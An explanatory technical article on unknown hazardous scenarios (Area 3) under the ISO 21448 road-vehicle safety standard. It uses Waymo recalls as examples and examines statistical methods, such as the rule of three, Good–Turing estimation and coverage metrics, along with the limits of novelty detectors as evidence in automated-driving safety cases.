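# Unknown unsafe scenarios in ISO 21448 and the limits of novelty detection as evidence

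## What does ISO 21448 mean by an unknown unsafe scenario?

ISO 21448 is the international standard for road-vehicle dangers that involve no malfunction. A car can run exactly as built and still behave dangerously, because the specification left something out or because the sensors and software are not good enough for the situation on the road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard in June 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Engineers call both the standard and its subject SOTIF. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows the scenario and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in it. Area 3 contains the hazardous scenarios that the developer does not know about. It is the hardest area to argue about because nobody can list the scenarios in it.

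### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car, but then let it drive into the standing water. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (WPXI, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

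None of these accounts mentions a dead sensor, a crashed computer or a failed brake. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that nothing was broken, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, does call the problem a defect. But NHTSA also estimated that all of the recalled cars had it, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), whereas a part that wears out fails in some cars and not in others. Waymo's interim remedy is also consistent with nothing being broken. The company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, which changes where and when the cars drive but repairs no component.

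Functional safety, the older discipline, deals with malfunctions, in which an electronic system departs from what its designers intended, such as a camera going blank or a braking computer sending a wrong value. The functional safety standard, the ISO 26262 series, assumes that the intended functionality is safe, as ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448. SOTIF does not make that assumption. It is the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficient specification or performance in a system that works as built.

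The border between the two is less sharp than this sounds. ISO concedes that such an insufficiency could count as a systematic fault, a design fault that every copy of a product shares. It separates the two standards mainly because the countermeasures differ. In San Antonio, a more reliable braking circuit would not have helped, because the car lacked a response that would bring it to a full stop for deep water on a faster road.

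### How a hazard arises without a fault

In ISO 21448, a scene is a snapshot of the road, everyone on it and the weather. A scenario is a sequence of scenes with the actions and events that link them. For example, a tree falls onto the street 50 metres ahead and the car reacts. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the developer designed the automated system to operate, such as the place, the time of day, the weather or the vehicle's speed.

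A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming that contributes to hazardous behaviour once something in the scenario, called the triggering condition, sets it off. The shortcoming can be in the specification, as in ISO's example of an adaptive cruise control whose specified following distance is incomplete, so that the car drives too close to the one in front. It can also be in performance, as when a sensor has too short a range.

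ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misreading, and the insufficiency is the inaccurate perception. The unnecessary braking requires both, so it would not happen with a better perception system or on a road without such signs.

"Hazardous" refers to the vehicle's behaviour, not the outcome. Sudden braking hurts nobody on an empty highway. It leads to harm only if the scenario also contains something like a car close behind and the people involved fail to get control of the situation in time. The taxi in San Antonio injured no one, but its behaviour was still hazardous.

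ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a risk is unreasonable when society judges it unacceptable in the given context. Developers turn this judgement into an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures have taken effect. The 2022 standard does not list this term among its definitions, although its clause on unknown scenarios relies on it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) similarly criticises the standard for applying "risk" and "acceptance criterion" variously to hazards, hazardous behaviour and the functionality as a whole, without making clear what the terms mean in each case. These meanings need to be settled before the risk from unknown scenarios can be quantified.

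### The four areas

The 2022 wording, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give it, divides the scenarios within the ODD into known and unknown, hazardous and not hazardous. With "unsafe" for "hazardous", and a robotaxi as the vehicle, the areas look like this:

- Area 1, known safe. The car approaches a red light on a dry street, with other cars waiting, and stops behind them. The developer has listed the scenario and tested it.
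- Area 2, known unsafe. The car enters a freeway work zone that is closed to traffic. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over this in 2026 after at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), and kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.
- Area 3, unknown unsafe. The car drives into deep water on a 40 mph road, at a time when nobody at the company has yet recognised that it would.
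- Area 4, unknown safe. A roll of carpet falls off a van. No engineer ever considered this, but the car treats the carpet as an obstacle and steers around it.

An example for Area 3 has to be historical or invented, because a dangerous scenario belongs to Area 2 as soon as a developer can describe it in its own product. Even the flood is a doubtful example. WPXI cites a local newspaper report that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio on 4 April, while Fox Business reports that regulators count 20 April as the first incident. If Waymo's engineers already understood the earlier event when the creek took the second car, the scenario was in Area 2 by then. The press reports do not establish what the company knew and when.

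Scenarios can move between the areas. A developer who discovers a dangerous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2. The discovery alone does not make the car safer, but a redesign or a restriction on use can then move the scenario to Area 1. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed freeway lanes, which had come up before, and over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. A scenario's area depends on the vehicle as much as on the road. The same flooded lane is safe for a car that stops in front of it, and a software update can make the scenario safe or unsafe.

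Area 4 gets little attention. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) includes it for completeness and then does not use it again. It matters more once a car has an alarm for unfamiliar things, because an alarm in Area 4 interrupts a safe drive.

### Unknown to whom

The standard does not formally define "known" or "unknown" either. According to the notes to its definitions, an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's lifecycle, which makes sense only if the words describe what people have found out so far. The 2019 text supports this reading, since every hazardous scenario detected during development moves into Area 2. An unknown scenario is one that the developer has not identified. "The developer" can include people at more than one company. A supplier may know a limit of its radar that the car maker does not, so under the 2019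 text, manufacturers and suppliers should work together to discover limitations.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) draws on an annex of the 2019 document to distinguish two ways a scenario can be unknown. It can involve a factor that nobody has thought of, or an unforeseen combination of familiar factors, such as heavy rain, glare, a slippery surface and another car cutting in. The flood looks like the second kind. A robotaxi company almost certainly knew that roads flood, and Waymo said the problem was with flooded lanes "specific to higher-speed roadways".

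"Unknown" has a different meaning when applied to a neural network. The perception software in an automated car learns from a large collection of recorded examples, its training data, and an input is unfamiliar to the model when it is unlike those examples, whether or not any engineer has thought about it. The two meanings overlap often enough that they are easy to confuse, but engineers may have anticipated an input that is unlike the training data, or missed a scenario whose inputs resemble the training data.

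Suppose the engineers have listed horse-drawn carriages as a hazard and written tests for them, but the training data contains no pictures of them. The developer already knows about carriages, so the tested scenarios belong to Area 1 or Area 2 even though the model was never trained on them. The opposite case is the cruise control whose specification of following distance is incomplete. The traffic ahead looks like the traffic in many training images, so a novelty detector would find nothing unfamiliar in the camera image. If nobody has noticed the gap in the specification, the resulting scenarios still belong to Area 3.

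*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) criticises a tendency in the research literature to equate unfamiliar inputs with unsafe ones, and points out that an autonomous system can operate safely in an unknown scenario. There are therefore three separate questions about any scenario: whether the developer knows it, whether its inputs resemble the training data, and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in it. ISO 21448 defines its four areas using the first and third questions but not the second.

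### From the 2019 specification to the coming revision

The four areas date from January 2019, when ISO issued the document as a "publicly available specification", a provisional form that precedes a full standard. The specification was intended mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the usual 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. At those two levels, a human driver still has to watch the road. Developers could also consider it for higher levels, but were warned that additional measures might be necessary.

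The full 2022 standard extends the scope to levels 1 to 5, reworks the definitions, and adds a clause on what the developer does after the cars are on the road. It excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, cyberattacks, deliberate abuse of a system, and existing functions with well-established test methods, such as airbags.

In 2019 the areas were called "safe" and "unsafe". The draft that ISO put to a vote in January 2021, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), has a clause on "unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)", and the published standard kept "hazardous". "Hazardous" is more exact because it ties the label to the vehicle's behaviour, but both words refer to the same scenarios.

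ISO 21448 is being revised. DIN, the German standards institute, says in its entry *Road vehicles* that the project started on 14 October 2025. ISO's catalogue lists a second edition, under the French title *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, as an approved project that will replace the 2022 text. The latest recorded step is the start of a working-draft study on 3 July 2026, listed in the Serbian standards institute's entry *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. A working draft is an early stage, so the 2022 edition is still the one to use in safety arguments in late 2026. ISO is also redrafting the vocabulary part of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the ISO 26262 series, which supplies ISO 21448's definitions of risk and unreasonable risk.

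### Regions without a unit

ISO draws the areas as regions with borders, which encourages people to talk about making Area 3 small. The 2019 text calls the areas a "mental model" and suggests imagining the size of each as the proportion of scenarios that falls into it. Its goal for Area 3 was to minimise the area with an acceptable level of effort, but it explained the area in parentheses as "the risk of the unknown", which conflates the proportion of scenarios with their risk. The 2022 edition separates the two. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the size of an area as representing the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. The aim for Area 3 is now to reduce the probability of hazardous behaviour in unknown scenarios to an acceptable level.

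The number of scenarios depends on how finely their parameters are divided. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, give the example of a car that drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. In steps of 1 km/h, that makes 41 car speeds and 5 walking speeds, or 205 scenarios. In steps of 0.1 km/h, the same ranges make 401 times 41, or 16,441. A proportion changes less with step size, but someone has to decide whether a rare speed counts as much as a common one. Birkemeyer and colleagues found no method or metric in the standard for the size of the hazardous set. The standard does offer 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, but that is a separate problem.

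Even an exact count of the scenarios in Area 3 would be a poor guide to danger, because it leaves out how often cars meet them. Suppose one developer has 1,000 scenarios in Area 3 and its cars meet each of them once in a billion kilometres, for a total of one hazardous encounter per million kilometres. Another developer has only one scenario in Area 3, but its cars meet it once every 100,000 kilometres, so they have ten times as many hazardous encounters over the same distance. It is therefore worth arguing that "Area 3 is small" only if this means that the residual risk from unknown unsafe scenarios is low.

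### Alarms for the unfamiliar

A developer makes such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An independent assessor judges whether the argument holds.

One proposed piece of evidence is a novelty detector, a component that flags inputs unlike its reference data while the car drives. The machine-learning literature mostly calls it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. When it flags an input, the vehicle slows down, stops or hands over control as a fallback.

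A detector's detection rate is the share of novel inputs that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. If a detector flags 190 of 200 pictures of novel objects and 500 of 10,000 familiar pictures, its detection rate is 95% and its false alarm rate is 5%.

To collect those 200 pictures, the team had to think of the objects in them. A known unknown is a kind of novelty that the perception model never trained on but that the developer thought of and could put in a test set, such as the horse-drawn carriage. An unknown unknown is a kind of novelty that nobody on the project thought of, so no test set includes it. The 95% was therefore measured only on known unknowns.

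Suppose the developer cites the 95% detection rate in its safety case, arguing that the car will notice most of what the engineers failed to foresee and that little danger is left in the scenarios they do not know. The assessor must decide whether this rate is evidence that Area 3 is small. The rate was measured on novelties that someone chose, but nobody can list the scenarios in Area 3, and some of them, like the one with the cruise control, contain nothing unfamiliar.

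## How can anyone estimate how much is still unknown?

To claim that Area 3 has become smaller, a developer needs some measure of the risk in it. Several measures require no novelty detector and use records that a test fleet produces anyway, such as the distance driven without a hazardous event or the number of scenario types seen only once.

### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

Under ISO 21448, as Birkemeyer and colleagues quote it, the question is whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small". The acceptance criterion must define how small that is. ISO gives the example of one accident per X km, derived from traffic statistics. The developer then translates the criterion into validation targets, which are values that a test can check. One of ISO's examples is a run of Y hours without any hazardous behaviour. ISO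 does not specify X or Y, so each developer has to choose and justify them.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Lina Putze and colleagues, points out that the standard's clauses on evaluating hazards, analysing triggering conditions and planning tests don't require developers to quantify risk. Yet the standard's examples of how to justify a criterion are mostly quantitative. One is the "positive risk balance", which requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes. Putze and colleagues argue that a developer who sets a numerical limit on harm must also quantify the remaining risk.

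*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) retraces a worked example from an annex of the standard for an automatic emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. Such braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the annex allows it no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer finds that rate by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. If there is one collision per 2 million km, the system may brake without reason at most once per 2 million km. The developer can add a safety factor to make this limit stricter.

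### The rule of three

A developer can use the Poisson distribution to calculate how long test cars must drive without a hazardous event to show that they meet this criterion. The distribution applies if events happen independently, never two at once, and at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability of driving n hours without an event is then e^(−rn). This probability falls as r rises, and reaches 5% when r = −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After n hours without an event, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 1,000 hours, the bound is 3 events per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours.

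To show with 95% confidence that an event's rate per kilometre is below some limit A, the cars have to drive 3/A kilometres without the event. The emergency braking system would need 6 million km without an unnecessary braking. The formula in the annex is the same, except that the developer can choose a different confidence level.

This bound applies to unknown scenarios even if no one has identified them. If all hazardous events together are rarer than 3/n, then the hazardous events in unknown scenarios are too. The test only requires that someone notices a hazardous event when it happens, and that the test drives resemble the driving the cars will do later.

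In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock compared driverless cars with the 2013 death rate on US roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, or 11 million hours of driving between them.

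Even this assumes that no fatal crash happens during the test. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars. More frequent events need less driving. At the benchmark of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives about 1.6 million miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

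The annex of ISO 21448 gives a way to reduce the test mileage. Most hazardous behaviour harms nobody, so the developer may calculate a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour by dividing the tolerable rate of harm by the probability that such behaviour leads to harm. If one in 1,000 dangerous manoeuvres kills someone, the tolerable rate of dangerous manoeuvres is 1,000 times the tolerable rate of deaths. The cars would then need to drive only 275,000 miles, but without a single dangerous manoeuvre. Putze and colleagues object that the annex treats such probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system. For example, a car programmed to favour motorways will more often have a truck in front of it. The problem is worse for Area 3, because nobody can say how often a still unseen kind of behaviour would kill.

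If a hazardous event happens before the end of the run, the test has failed. The developer can't extend the run until the average looks good again, because this would raise the chance that a bad system passes. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the developer has to start a new test, and has to modify the system first if the event was severe enough. The developer can plan from the outset to tolerate one event, but the required distance then rises from 3/A to about 4.7/A. Philip Koopman, a professor who works on the safety of automated vehicles, writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update or change in the environment potentially invalidates the earlier experience. A company that updates its software every few weeks can't easily collect 275 million miles on one version.

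Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the driving required, including simulation, routes with many difficult situations and statistics that use earlier results. They found that all ten had substantial shortcomings or missing steps, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current level 2 systems. That amount is feasible, but the calculation above would require far more.

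### Types that turn up only once

A developer can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much of what the cars will meet is new, which can't be learned from a run without hazardous events. Alan Turing had the idea during his wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

A team can use its driving log to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. The team sorts every logged encounter into a type, such as "cyclist overtakes on the right" or "dog on the road", then divides the number of types that occur exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 40 types occur exactly once in 10,000 encounters, that chance is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

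To see why this works, we can remove one encounter from the log and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. If it doesn't, the encounter would have been new to a team with only the rest of the log. Doing this for every encounter in turn produces a new type exactly 40 times, once for each type that occurs only once. New types therefore came up in 0.4% of these trials, and a log with one more encounter will give almost the same figure.

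The estimate includes types that nobody has thought of, provided that people recognise them as new when they appear. But it covers all unknown scenarios, whether or not they are unsafe, and most of the 0.4% may belong to Area 4, like the roll of carpet. The team can restrict the count to encounters in which the car behaved hazardously. If it did so in 2 of the 40, the chance of a new hazardous type is about 2/10,000, or 0.02%, though an estimate based on two events is very uncertain. If the car never behaved hazardously, the estimate is zero, but the rule of three only supports an upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03% per encounter. At that rate, a car with ten encounters an hour could still have a hazardous one every 333 hours.

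The estimate also depends on how the team defines its types. With a few broad types like "pedestrian ahead" and "vehicle ahead", each type occurs many times in the log, so none occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero. If the team also records the weather, the speed and the colour of the pedestrian's coat, no two encounters are alike, so all 10,000 types occur exactly once and the estimate is 100%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. A useful division would put two encounters into the same type when the car handles them in the same way, but a team can judge this only for behaviour it already understands.

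Finally, the estimate assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mixture of conditions as the log. A log from dry summers in Phoenix provides little evidence about what a vehicle will encounter in its first winter in another city.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a related method based on the size of the log. It treats scenario categories like the pictures in a sticker album, with each recorded scenario as a random draw. It adds a hypothetical new category with a chosen frequency and calculates how many draws are needed to see every category, including the new one, at least once at a given confidence level. A log of that size should contain all categories that are more frequent than the hypothetical one.

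For a single category, the calculation is close to the rule of three. A category that makes up 0.03% of encounters has a 95% chance of appearing in a log of 10,000. Rarer categories are less likely to appear, and many of them can add up. If 10,000 categories each make up one in a million encounters, together they account for 1% of all encounters, but the log will probably contain only about 100 of those categories.

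### Koopman's heavy tail

The usual way to improve an automated car is to drive it, find a failure and fix it. Whether this works depends on how many different failures are left. In his NASA workshop talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two cases. In both, the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles. The first case has 100 kinds of surprise, and the second has 100,000. The last row of the table adds what a Good–Turing count of these surprises would find.

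| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | all, about 10 times each | about 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |

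In the second case, the developer fixes about 1,000 problems and the car is hardly any safer. Each fix moves one kind of scenario out of Area 3, but that kind would have recurred only once in 100 billion miles, so after all the fixes 99% of the risk in Area 3 remains. The number of discoveries is therefore a poor measure of progress.

A developer can in principle find out which case it is in, but only after a great deal of driving. In the second case, 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a kind seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that 99% of future surprises will also be new. That is one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, the same figure that Koopman gives. After only 10 million miles, however, the fleet has met about ten surprises in either case. About nine of them are of a kind seen once in the first case and all ten are in the second, a difference too small to tell the cases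 apart.

The tail may not be this heavy. Koopman himself put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a power law fits the behaviour of both human-driven and automated vehicles well, including rare and dangerous deviations. Under a power law, extreme deviations are much more common than under the bell curve that many models assume. This makes Koopman's second case more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the finding is about how far vehicles stray from normal behaviour, not how many kinds of scenario exist.

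The example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. But engineers who see a sofa on the road can make the car stop for large objects in general. Koopman's own summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), accepts that generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations will help. It concludes that a heavy tail could still prevent developers from ever reaching acceptable safety just by driving and fixing the problems they find, and that cars will therefore need a way to detect when they have met a surprise. This is a good reason to build a novelty detector, but it is not evidence that any particular detector works.

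### Coverage and saturation

A developer can work out which scenarios are missing from its log instead of waiting for rare ones to turn up. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes each segment of a test drive by features that are either present or absent, such as oncoming traffic. Each combination of features is a scenario class, so n independent features produce 2^n classes. In a small example with three features, the recorded drive contains one of the eight possible classes, so coverage is 12.5%. The developer also learns which seven classes are missing and can test them.

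This partly answers the heavy-tail argument, because the test team no longer has to encounter every rare combination by chance. It helps with unforeseen combinations of familiar factors, one of the two ways a scenario can be unknown, but not with factors that nobody thought of. If the developer leaves standing water off the list of features, its fleet can reach 100% coverage without ever encountering a flood. The number of classes also doubles with each new feature, so twenty independent features make more than a million classes. The real number is lower where features depend on each other; for example, a car can't overtake on a single-lane road.

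A database can also reach high coverage with only a few categories. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives the example of a database with two categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, which together give 100% coverage on one of the paper's metrics. The paper therefore distinguishes coverage from completeness, which also depends on whether the driving data contain all relevant details of the ODD and whether the collected scenarios describe all relevant details in the data. Unlike coverage, completeness can't be calculated from the database alone and has to be supported by argument.

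A team can measure saturation without a finished list of scenario types. It plots the number of different types it has seen against the distance driven. The curve is steep at first and flattens as new types become rare. Its slope is roughly what Good–Turing estimates, so if the last 1,000 encounters brought four new types, the chance that the next encounter brings another is again about 0.4%. A flat curve shows that new types are rare among all encounters, which is not enough if the dangerous ones are much rarer still. In Koopman's second case, the unsafe surprises would barely show up in a curve of all encounters, while a separate curve for them would still be rising in almost a straight line after a billion miles.

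### Adding up the known risks

Research on quantifying SOTIF adds up the risks of individual scenarios. Putze and colleagues describe a method that de Gelder and colleagues published in 2021. It calculates the risk of a class of scenarios from how often cars meet it, how severe the harm would be and how well the people or system involved can control the situation. De Gelder and colleagues recorded experienced human drivers on a prescribed route to find out how often each class occurs, and used simulations for the other two factors. Putze and colleagues object that an automated car may not meet the same scenarios as often as a human driver does. They also note that the simulations included two triggering conditions but not the probability of these conditions.

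Putze and colleagues propose an upper limit on the probability of a particular harm. They first list the chains of events that can lead to it. Each chain consists of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E, in which the behaviour coincides with a situation where it can do harm. The probability of each chain is

P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B and T) × P(harm given E, B and T),

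and the sum over all chains is the limit. One of their examples is a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The automated car may follow too closely because its sensors can't see the ice, or it may react to a falling plate with a badly planned evasive manoeuvre. Either chain can end with the ice hitting the car and injuring the people inside, so the developer has to include both. The annex of ISO 21448 omits this addition, as if every harm had only one cause.

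The sum is an upper limit only if the harm never happens in an unlisted way, which Putze and colleagues state as an assumption. A flood that nobody has listed adds nothing to the total. To include Area 3, the developer would have to add a term for all the missing chains, and the formula gives no value for it. The rule of three could provide a bound, but only after a long drive without events, which the decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary.

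### Why alarms undercount what is new

Sorting 10,000 encounters by hand takes a long time, and a large fleet records millions. A novelty detector seems to reduce this work because the team looks only at the encounters that set off an alarm. The team discards the false alarms, sorts the rest into types and applies Good–Turing.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 encounters, 40 are of a type that appears exactly once among the confirmed alarms. The estimate is again 0.4%, but it is now the chance that the next encounter is of a new type *and* sets off an alarm. If the detector misses half of the encounters of a new type, the chance of meeting one is 0.8%.

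Let p be the frequency of a type that hasn't yet appeared among the alarms, and d the share of its occurrences that the detector flags. The developer wants the sum of p over all such types, but the alarms only give an estimate of the sum of p × d. Since d can't be greater than 1, the estimate is on average too low unless the detector flags every occurrence. A type that the detector never flags adds nothing to the estimate, even if the cars encounter it every week.

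Discarding the false alarms doesn't correct this, because it only removes alarms that shouldn't be there. It doesn't add the ones that are missing.

The developer could try to correct for this by dividing the estimate by the detection rate, which at 95% raises it from 0.4% to 0.42%. But the 95% comes from tests on known unknowns, and the detector may catch a far smaller share of the novelties that nobody thought of. In the example above, the correct divisor was 50%, and the developer could not have learned this from the alarm records.

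The number of alarms is no better as a measure of progress over time. If a new software version raises half as many confirmed alarms, the cars may be encountering fewer unfamiliar things, or the detector may have become worse at detecting them. In the second case, the developer would report that Area 3 is shrinking even though the detector is missing more novelties.

To estimate how much the detector misses, reviewers have to check a random sample of the encounters it did not flag. By the rule of three, if they check 30,000 such encounters and find nothing new, they can say with 95% confidence that the detector misses a novelty in fewer than one in 10,000 of them. But in a fleet that records 10 million unflagged encounters, this result would still be compatible with up to 1,000 missed novelties.

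## Where in the ISO 21448 workflow do runtime alarms and development-time discovery act?

Engineers can run a novelty detector over recorded drives to find scenarios they had not thought of, or a car can run it on the road and slow down when it raises an alarm. ISO 21448 covers the work on a system in nine clauses, from specification in clause 5 to operation in clause 13. A detector could serve as part of the car under clause 8, as a search tool for validation under clause 11, or as a monitor of cars in service under clause 13.

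### The workflow, clause by clause

Suppose a company is developing a robotaxi, and nobody there has thought of trucks that carry wind turbine blades. The blade sticks out several metres behind the trailer, at windscreen height. The car's software treats the trailer's tail lights as the end of the truck, so the car would drive into the blade. For this company, the scenario is in Area 3.

In clause 5, the team specifies what the car should do and designs the system, including countermeasures for known shortcomings. At this stage the team writes down only scenarios it knows about, and these do not include the blade truck.

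In clause 6, the team identifies hazards, evaluates their risk and sets the acceptance criteria. Hazards come from the vehicle's behaviour, so the list will include failing to stop for an obstacle, even before the team knows which scenarios would cause it.

In Clause 7, the team looks for the causes of hazardous behaviour. These include potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the sensors, planning algorithms and actuators, as well as foreseeable misuse. The team then estimates whether the car's response is acceptable. A scenario can leave Area 3 at this stage without any driving if, for instance, an engineer asks what the car does behind a truck with a long load. In this example, no engineer asks that question, so the scenario stays in Area 3.

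In clause 8, the team deals with the responses it found unacceptable. The options ISO lists include changing the system, restricting its use and handing over control. The team then updates the specification and repeats the affected steps. A successful change moves a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1.

Putting a novelty detector in the car would be a change of this kind, though an unusual one, because it doesn't respond to a particular triggering condition. ISO defines a functional modification as an alteration of a functional specification, so the company has to specify both what the detector should flag and what the car does after an alarm. In ISO's definition, a fallback follows a failure, or the detection of a functional insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behaviour. A novelty alarm is weaker evidence than any of these, since it only means that the input is unlike the reference data.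 The company has to decide whether that justifies interrupting a drive.

Without a detector, misjudging where the truck ends is a single-point functional insufficiency, ISO's term for one that leads directly to hazardous behaviour. Adding a detector makes it a multiple-point insufficiency, because the car then hits the blade only if the detector also raises no alarm or the fallback fails. The gain is small if the detector tends to fail in the same situations as the perception software.

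In clause 9, the team plans the tests, and no scenario moves between areas. In clause 10, the team tests the known scenarios, first for sensing, planning and actuation separately and then for the whole system. If the car handles a scenario safely, that scenario belongs in Area 1. Otherwise, the team returns to clause 8. The team can also test the detector in clause 10, but only on known unknowns.

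Clause 11 deals with scenarios that nobody has listed. During months of test driving, a car may come up behind a blade truck. If the safety driver brakes in time, the only trace may be a few seconds of video among thousands of hours. An engineer can run a novelty detector over the recordings and look at the most unfamiliar ones first. If the footage of the blade truck is near the top of the list, the scenario moves to Area 2 and the team returns to clause 8.

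Under ISO 21448, clause 11 should produce validation results and an evaluation of the residual risk. A search tool can contribute discoveries to the validation results, but it can't evaluate the residual risk by itself, because a count of alarms leaves out whatever the detector missed.

In clause 12, the team evaluates whether it has achieved SOTIF and makes a recommendation on release. The company would present the detector's test results as evidence at this step, which doesn't move any scenario either.

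Clause 13 applies once customers are using the cars. It covers what the company should observe in the field, and how it evaluates and resolves the problems it finds. A detector can help select which recordings the cars send back, even if its alarms don't affect the driving. A scenario can leave Area 3 this way years after release, and the team then has to return to the earlier clauses.

### Two ways out of Area 3

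During development, the company first learns about the blade truck, which moves the scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. It then redesigns every car in the fleet to handle the truck safely, which moves the scenario from Area 2 to Area 1.

By contrast, an alarm in a moving car can make a scenario safe before anyone at the company knows about it. When the detector flags the blade, the car drops back and stops safely at the roadside. In effect, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 4, the unknown safe scenarios, and stays there until somebody reads the log.

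This is true only "in effect", because ISO 21448 assigns scenarios, not single encounters, to the areas. If the detector flags the blade every time and the fallback always works, the scenario belongs to Area 4 for a car with this detector. But the detector may flag the blade in daylight and miss it at dusk. The scenario at dusk is then still in Area 3, and the company can't know where the boundary is because it doesn't know about blade trucks.

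Only the runtime alarm can protect the first people who meet a new danger. This matters most if Koopman's heavy tail exists, because fixing a type of surprise that rarely recurs protects almost nobody. For a danger that recurs every week, a redesign is much better, since a car that relies on the alarm has to interrupt its trip every time it meets the danger.

The alarm also needs a fallback that suits the danger. In the May 2026 flooding recall, for example, the cars could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

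### From one alarm to a new release

After the car has stopped behind the blade truck, the company can still learn from the encounter. This takes several steps, and the scenario stays unknown if the company fails at any of the early ones.

The car first has to log the encounter. Besides the flagged image, engineers need the seconds before and after it, the readings from the other sensors, and a record of what the software had detected and planned. The car then uploads a short excerpt, since it records far more than it can send.

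In the next step, triage, a reviewer discards the false alarms and sorts the rest by whether the car would have behaved hazardously. The recording doesn't settle this, because the fallback stops the car safely whether it would otherwise have hit a blade or steered around a roll of carpet. Engineers can find out by replaying the encounter in a simulator with the fallback switched off.

If the simulated car hits the blade, the team has to name the triggering condition. In ISO 21448, the condition is only "potential" until someone has established that it can set off the behaviour. The name "wind turbine blade" covers one kind of load, while "load that extends behind the trailer" also covers pipes, ladders and tree trunks. With the broader name, one alarm can move many scenarios out of Area 3, into Area 1 if the existing fallback handles them safely and otherwise into Area 2. The team can also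 search older recordings for similar loads, possibly with the help of a language model.

In the redesign, the engineers might make the software treat anything solid at windscreen height as an obstacle, whether or not it seems to belong to a vehicle. They then repeat earlier tests, called regression tests, to check that the change hasn't made a safe scenario unsafe, for example by making the car brake for branches that hang over the road.

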